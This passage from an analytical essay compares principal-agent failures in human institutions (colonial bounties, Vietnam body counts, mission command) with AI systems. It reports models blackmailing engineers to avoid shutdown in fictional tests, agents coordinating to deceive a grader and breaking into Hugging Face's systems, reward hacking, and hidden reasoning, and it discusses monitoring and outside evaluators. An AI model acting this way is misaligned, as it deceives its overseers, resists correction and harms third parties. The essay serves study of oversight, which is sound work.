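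| Causal | The measure is only a sign of the aim, so changing it leaves the aim as it was. | Cooling the thermometer does not cure a fever. |
| Adversarial | Other people find out what scores well and use it for their own ends. | Hanoi residents cut the tails off live rats. |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's program does harm by moving resources around, but the regressional form of Goodhart's law can occur without anyone moving anything or responding to the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error unrelated to that goal. It shows that the effect of selecting only the highest scores depends on how common very large errors are.

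Suppose a college tests 1,000 applicants whose true ability runs from 0 to 10. Most results are accurate to within a point, but a clerk has accidentally added 50 points to ten randomly chosen papers. If the college admits the top 200, it gets about 190 strong students and the ten whose scores were inflated. If it admits only the top ten, it gets only those with inflated scores, and their average ability is no better than that of applicants chosen at random. Being more selective has made the result worse, even though the test was good overall and nobody cheated.

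Errors are *heavy-tailed* when very large ones are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when errors are heavy-tailed, the measure and the goal can become negatively related among the top scores, which they call the strong form of Goodhart's law. With bell-curve errors, the relation among the top scores weakens towards zero, but extremely slowly. They also found an intermediate case in which further selection neither helps nor harms.

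If a measure's correlation with the goal is 0.99, where 1 would be perfect, then by their rough rules heavy-tailed errors make it risky to select fewer than the top 14 per cent. With bell-curve errors, the same measure would remain a useful guide down to about one candidate in 50 billion. At a correlation of 0.9, the safe limit with heavy tails is nearly half of all candidates. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely with heavy tails would require a correlation of about 0.99995, which few measures of anything important could reach.

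If a measure's errors are unrelated to the goal, selecting too strictly mostly loses the benefit of the measure and brings the principal back to an average result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the result can be much worse when the largest errors occur in the worst cases. Investors who choose funds by reported profits might face this problem if fraudsters report the highest profits. The investor who selected most strictly would then be the most likely to choose a fraudulent fund.

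### Is there a single mechanism?

John and colleagues argue that a single mechanism explains cases from all these fields, and they extend it to brains and animals. The brain's dopamine signal normally accompanies things that are good for an animal, but a drug can raise it directly. A peahen judges a mate by his tail, but the tail can improve without the peacock becoming any healthier. They argue that relying on the measure makes it less reliable in these cases, as it did with the Hanoi bounty.

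The comparison is useful mainly as a warning. A measure's good record before anyone attached consequences to it is weak evidence that it will keep working afterwards. This is true of both bounties on rat tails and exam results, and people who know only their own field tend to learn it only when their own measures fail.

But calling it one mechanism hides differences that matter to anyone trying to repair a measure. Punishing cheats would have stopped some of the Hanoi rat farmers but not the college's clerical errors. Rechecking the papers would fix those errors but would not help in the multitask example, where the principal had counted the agent's hours correctly.

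The pressure that John and colleagues describe also does not always make things worse. The principal in Neth's example gains by maximising the proxy when starting from (2, 2), and a college can be very selective without harm if the errors follow a bell curve. John and colleagues allow for this by saying that the failure is often only partial, which is true but makes their general claim compatible with almost any outcome. The separate models can at least be proved wrong, because each predicts when the harm will appear and how large it will be.

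The idea is also difficult to apply to ecology. A colonial administration had an aim, so one can ask whether the rat tails served it. Natural selection has no aim, so a biologist has to choose a standard, such as the peahen's number of surviving chicks, before calling a peacock's tail a failure. John and colleagues have probably found a real family resemblance among these cases, produced by several mechanisms.

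### When a proxy stays useful

A principal can often prevent most of the harm by protecting what the proxy omits. In Neth's example, suppose the program may raise *x* without limit but must not let *y* fall below its starting level. From (3, 3) it stops at a true value of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. From (2, 2) it reaches 6 instead of 4.25. The principal does not need to know how much *y* is worth compared with *x*, only whether *y* has fallen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the omitted features stay the same, a suitably built proxy rises only when the true value does. An English eye hospital required to keep up its follow-up appointments while shortening the wait for new patients could not have met its target by letting existing patients go blind.

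This works only for omissions somebody has noticed. A program can't hold an unknown feature constant, and telling it to change as little as possible may stop it from doing the job.

Another approach is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a principal can do well by rewarding whichever features currently matter most and updating the list as the situation changes, provided that the program changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its importance, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. His more modest version is to pursue the best available proxy, watch whether things are improving overall, and stop when they get worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on the risks of misspecified objectives, cites several earlier works that propose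 limiting how hard a program optimises.

Large errors matter more than small ones, so the best place to look for them is among the highest scores. The college could have avoided its trouble by rereading its top ten papers, without making the test any more accurate for the other 990 applicants. The same check is worth making when a division reports an extraordinary body count or a bank branch reports extraordinary sales.

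Stopping in time is harder because the true value may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a drought or a hostile army, and it may fall long after the proxy has risen. An American officer who commanded a unit in Vietnam for six months had usually gone home before anyone could tell whether the villagers trusted their government less.

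## What the cases share and where AI systems differ

In most of the seven cases, somebody noticed the trouble early, and it continued because that person could not or would not stop it.

### The seven cases side by side

In the table, an agent "knew" if it recognised that it was departing from what its principal wanted. For programs, the only evidence of this is what they wrote while they worked.

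| Case | Where the delegation broke | Did the agent know? | Who noticed | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwantung Army, 1931 | The officers' own goal | Yes | Japanese diplomats, before the attack | An envoy and cabinet orders, which failed |
| Body counts in Vietnam | The measure, and the strategy behind it | Those who invented bodies did, but many others thought killing was the job | Pentagon analysts and pacification advisers | More metrics, while high counts still helped careers |
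| Mission command | The statement of intent, at Spicheren | Kameke did not, but Steinmetz did | Moltke | Common training and tolerance of honest mistakes |
| Employment office | The measure | Probably, since interviewers hid job slips | The agency, then Blau | Several indices, which improved placements but encouraged hoarding |
| English waiting times | The measure, mostly close to the time limits | Those who altered records did | Inspectors, auditors and patients | Spot checks, and fuller auditing much later |
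| Programs trained by reward | The measure in the boat race, the learned goal in CoinRun | The game programs did not, but language models sometimes wrote that they did | The researchers | New rewards, varied training and better-protected tests |
| Agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | The measure and the agents' own goal | Many wrote that they did | OpenAI staff saw early signs, and Hugging Face shut the agents out | A pause, closer monitoring and new rewards |

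The table cannot show how often delegation fails, because most of these cases left good records only because something went wrong.

Early notice did little good by itself. Consul Hayashi reported the Kwantung Army's preparations three days before the explosion, but he could not give orders to a colonel. Pentagon analysts saw that nobody was penalized for overstating enemy losses, but the army went on promoting commanders with high counts. OpenAI's on-call staff learned in June 2026 that agents were using a message board and let the test continue. Another metric or a stronger warning would not have helped much in any of these cases.

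The agents differed far more in how much they knew, and this affects which remedies can work. Repeating the cabinet's wishes to Ishiwara would have been useless because he already knew them. The CoinRun program could not understand an explanation, so the researchers moved the coin.

Five of the seven cases involved a measure with consequences attached. Manchuria did not, so better measurement would have changed nothing there. Such measures did not always do more harm than good. English waiting-time targets shortened waits and probably saved lives, because a shorter wait is close to what a patient wants.

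Programs fit into the table fairly easily, but so would almost anything that acts on someone's behalf. It is less clear whether the economics of delegation also applies to programs.

### Does a cleverer agent do more harm?

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways AI could go badly wrong, neither beginning with a malicious machine that seizes power by surprise. In the first, machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue others. A program can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants. Christiano imagined companies raising profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reducing complaints by creating a false sense of security. He thought there might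 never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In the second, training produces programs that seek influence, since influence helps with many goals. These programs would game whatever standard people applied to them, and many might eventually fail at the same time.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the large literature on principals and agents contains nothing like this. In economics, *agency rent* is what an agent earns, beyond the pay needed to make the job worthwhile, because the principal cannot see everything.

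The fence from the earlier example shows how a rent arises. The painter would do the second coat for £30 extra. Suppose the owner cannot watch him, a missing coat shows up half the time, and the worst she can do then is withhold his bonus. If he does the work, he gains the bonus minus £30. If he skips it, he still gets the bonus half the time. The bonus must therefore be at least £60, which is £30 more than he would otherwise accept, and that £30 is his rent. In general the bonus must be at least £30/*d*, where *d* is the chance that she finds out. If *d* falls to one in ten, she must offer £300, and she will probably settle for one coat.

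Hanson thought that agents' rents would plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the value of their work, so people would gain from more capable AI even as the agents took more. He pointed out that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. He also imagined a twelve-year-old king choosing someone to manage the kingdom, and doubted that a smarter manager would, on average, leave the child worse off.

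The fence example partly supports Hanson. The painter's intelligence is not in the formula, and the owner can always limit her loss by refusing the deal. But a painter who is good at disguising a thin coat lowers *d*, so his claim depends on holding everything except intelligence equal.

The models also leave out much of what worried Christiano. They nearly always assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely the painter is to find a way to sell the house. An economist could add an unforeseen action, but the harm would then follow directly from that assumption. A 2020 search, which included consulting several contract theorists, found only two models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The results are also sensitive to small changes in the set-up, and most models assume that a court enforces the contract.

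Christiano does not think his scenario requires unusually large rents. Programs could collect ordinary rents and still gradually gain more influence over the future than people have. Agency theory estimates how much rent an agent can keep, but not how the agent will use it.

Hanson has replied that one can dismiss any theory by pointing out that its assumptions are imperfect, and that whoever thinks AI is radically different should have to show it. This is a fair demand, but the absence of a result isn't reassuring, because the theory provides little evidence for or against disaster.

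The military cases are more useful for understanding how an agent's intelligence affects its principal. Ability helps the principal when the agent shares the principal's aims, and does most harm when the agent does not and the principal cannot dismiss it. A cleverer Kameke would have been better for Moltke, because he might have recognised that he was facing a whole French corps, but a cleverer Ishiwara would have been worse for the Japanese cabinet.

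Some researchers are optimistic because they expect AI developers to keep that power. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, since progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. This ability to correct mistakes is like the fence owner's right to turn down the deal, and it lasts only while somebody can still withdraw a faulty model.

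### Where a program's aims come from

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the economists' framework to AI along three axes. The *objectives* axis concerns whether a system's formal objective captures what its principal wants, the *information* axis concerns whether people can observe and check the system, and the *principals* axis concerns whose interests count. Improving a system on one axis may not improve it on another, so a system could have a perfect objective and still produce work that nobody can verify.

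According to LaCroix, the basic difference between people and programs is that people bring their own values to a job, while a program's "values" are only an objective function that somebody programmed. On this view, a person and an AI system have no inherent conflict. Conflict arises only because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly.

This describes the boat race well but not CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the program still learned to head for the end of the level. LaCroix's information axis covers changes between training and use, so CoinRun might belong there. Placing it there would explain why nobody foresaw the fault, but not how the program acquired the wrong goal.

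Language models start with even more tendencies that nobody asked for. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes took actions such as blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this behaviour came mostly from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of human text, including science fiction about disobedient machines, rather than from Anthropic's later training accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of conversations. When the model instead had tools to use and a dilemma to resolve, it apparently treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it.

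Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had some other name, which fits this explanation. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehavior, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. That is weaker evidence, since the training could correct the behavior even if a lack of such stories had not caused it.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals of their own, such as survival, and are willing to deceive people to pursue them. Phelps and Ranson (2023), whose abstract appears in a comment on Hanson's post, argue that training cannot remove the conflict between such an agent and its principal. In their experiment, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's aims in a simple online shopping task. But GPT-4 kept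 more rigidly to its earlier alignment than GPT-3.5 did, which suggests that training strongly influenced its behavior.

LaCroix is right that a program has no goals before training, whereas Ishiwara had his own views about a coming war. But by the time a user gives a language model a task, it already has tendencies that its developers did not choose. The user is therefore in much the same position as an employer hiring a stranger.

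AI developers have more power than an employer, but the difference is one of degree. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that economists treat people's goals as fixed and look for incentives to work around them, while AI developers try to build the goals in. Yet parents, religions and military leaders also try to change what people want, and developers are limited by their tools. The Prussian army did something similar to AI training, but more slowly, when it selected officer candidates for boldness and trained them for years.

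### Whose goals count

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues its operator's goals. *Social alignment* means that it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one of their examples, a developer who wants fair decisions leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applicants. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the developer did not get what he wanted. In another example, a developer learns that his program for keeping people on a social network is increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The program does what he wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

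Better engineering would help the first developer but would only make the second one's program more effective, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws, markets and social norms for the second kind of problem.

Human cases divide in the same way. If the Kwantung Army had fully obeyed Tokyo, Japan would still have been guarding a railway on Chinese territory, and army headquarters would still have been preparing to use force the following year. In the Hugging Face case, both kinds of failure occurred, because the agents did not do what OpenAI wanted and they harmed a company that had no part in the test.

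LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance as well as engineering. One example in the paper is software that predicts crime from past arrests. When the arrest records are biased, the communities that suffer most from the predictions have the least power to correct them. The point is sound, but the engineering is not secondary, because a government that had fairly settled whose interests should count would still need a program that followed its instructions.

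### Copies, speed and punishment

An organisation made up of copies of one model has less variety of judgement than one made up of people. The 9th Infantry Division in Vietnam had General Ewell, who pressed for high body counts, but also Colonel Seibert, who wondered whether a low count meant that his men were doing their job. If ten inspectors each overlook one fault in five and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they are copies that overlook the fault for the same reason, the chance is still one in five. Real copies fall between these extremes, since a few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part although most of them were copies of one model.

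Copies also let a mistake spread quickly. The first OpenAI agent left its note on 8 July, and agents got into Hugging Face's systems three days later. French officials in Hanoi took about three months to notice the rats without tails. Korinek and Balwit observe that malware and nuclear weapons also have speed and reach, but neither makes plans.

A program has no career, pension or fear of a court-martial, so it is unclear what would count as punishment in Feaver's model of obedience. OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack, but there is no sign that this prospect influenced any agent. The agents did go to great lengths to avoid disqualification by a grader, which suggests they reacted to something like punishment.

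Having no career can also be an advantage, because an honest program has none of the concern for promotion that kept officers in Vietnam quiet.

Developers can also run a program again from the same starting point with one thing changed, as researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research did when they gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. Historians cannot rerun the evening of 18 September 1931 to see what would have happened without General Tatekawa's dinner. Outside researchers can run such experiments on a model only if its developer lets them, and METR could not run any on the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

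Finally, people can read some of a program's reasoning, as investigators did after the Hugging Face attack, whereas nobody knows what Tatekawa thought of the plot. Companies can also search far more of these records than any army could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. Software picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed.

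This advantage may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers are therefore trying to read the calculations inside a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe another's internal state in words, and a third to reconstruct the state from that description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description must contain more of the original information. With this method they found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. An accurate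 reconstruction does not prove that a description means what it appears to mean, so they checked their main findings by other methods.

### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried something like mission command with Claude Sonnet 4 by teaching it the reasons for good behaviour. In three fictional situations that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it did so in 22 per cent of cases on average.

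They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The AI gave these reasons in its answer, not in private reasoning.

Another set of examples, in which the AI advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of direct examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered, as the rate rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

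Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations can also change what a model learns from later examples. They trained models first on documents about the values the models were meant to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their documents differed. An officer given an order without its purpose has to guess the purpose, and a model given an example without an explanation seems to face much the same difficulty.

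Teaching the reasons therefore carries over better than expected, but the tests were fictional, and good behaviour in one kind of situation may not extend to others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues present teaching reasons as a way to avoid this problem, and their model trained on advice did better on a broader set of tests. Seven months later, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, still warned that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

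The other ground is that an agent can know the reasons and still act badly, as many of those that attacked Hugging Face did. Training of this kind has to affect what a model does as well as what it can explain, and the fall in misbehaviour suggests that it sometimes does. No one has yet tested it under conditions as hard as several days of work on an impossible task alongside hundreds of agents inclined to cheat.

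### Making one agent responsible

When several people could fix a problem, each may leave it to the others, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than a single agent but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

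In one task, agents wrote a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and keeping to the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To catch 95 per cent of them, the program had to treat at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated nobody else. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

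Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and each programmer wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company could not have predicted a team's behavior from a single agent's behavior, or from the team's results on a different task.

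Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Allowing for those three behaviours cut the difference to 4 points, so most of it seems to come from nobody in the team taking charge of the whole program. The link between these behaviours and the difference was much weaker on the news task.

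They then tried various remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's part, worked better and raised the sepsis score by 26 points. Combining this with a written statement of the safety requirements was the most reliable remedy and raised the score by 32 points.

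The combination resembles mission command because one agent has both the authority to depart from its narrow assignment and a statement of what the whole project must achieve. The statement alone improved results by 15 points, and it apparently made the agents more cautious but no more likely to test the program.

All the models came from Anthropic, and each team had a shared goal and no member trying to subvert it, which limits what the result implies for cases like the Hugging Face attack. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues from that attack and others that safe individual agents often do not make a safe group. But the OpenAI agents did have a leader of sorts, the agent that coordinated the deception of the grader. A leader makes a group more effective at whatever the leader is pursuing. Naming a responsible member remedies neglect, but it would probably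 have made a group like that one more dangerous unless the leader had been reliable.

### Inspectors in residence

AI companies have had something like the English health service's audit hole, because they test their own models and decide what to publish. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outsiders much closer access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch, METR may say publicly when something has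 been removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outsiders who can see the evidence may therefore be able to vouch for conclusions the public cannot check. This is a considerable improvement on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI agreed the questions beforehand and supplied the records.

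Outside scrutiny had already proved useful before the arrangement began. Anthropic had searched its records for cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests, and had reported three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. In all four, the models had wrongly been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later described less serious cases, with minimal effects outside the company.

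A month before the inspectors started work, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. The terms announced in October improve independence somewhat, since Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but they don't settle whether six people are enough or what happens if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

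In Feaver's terms, the inspectors raise the chance of detection but leave the punishment almost unchanged. They can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it from training or releasing a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would require large AI companies to admit such evaluators and let regulators block releases, and even training, where they judged the risk unacceptable. Without such a law, METR's position is a little like that of Consul Hayashi in Mukden, except that Hayashi could report only to his own government and METR can tell the public.
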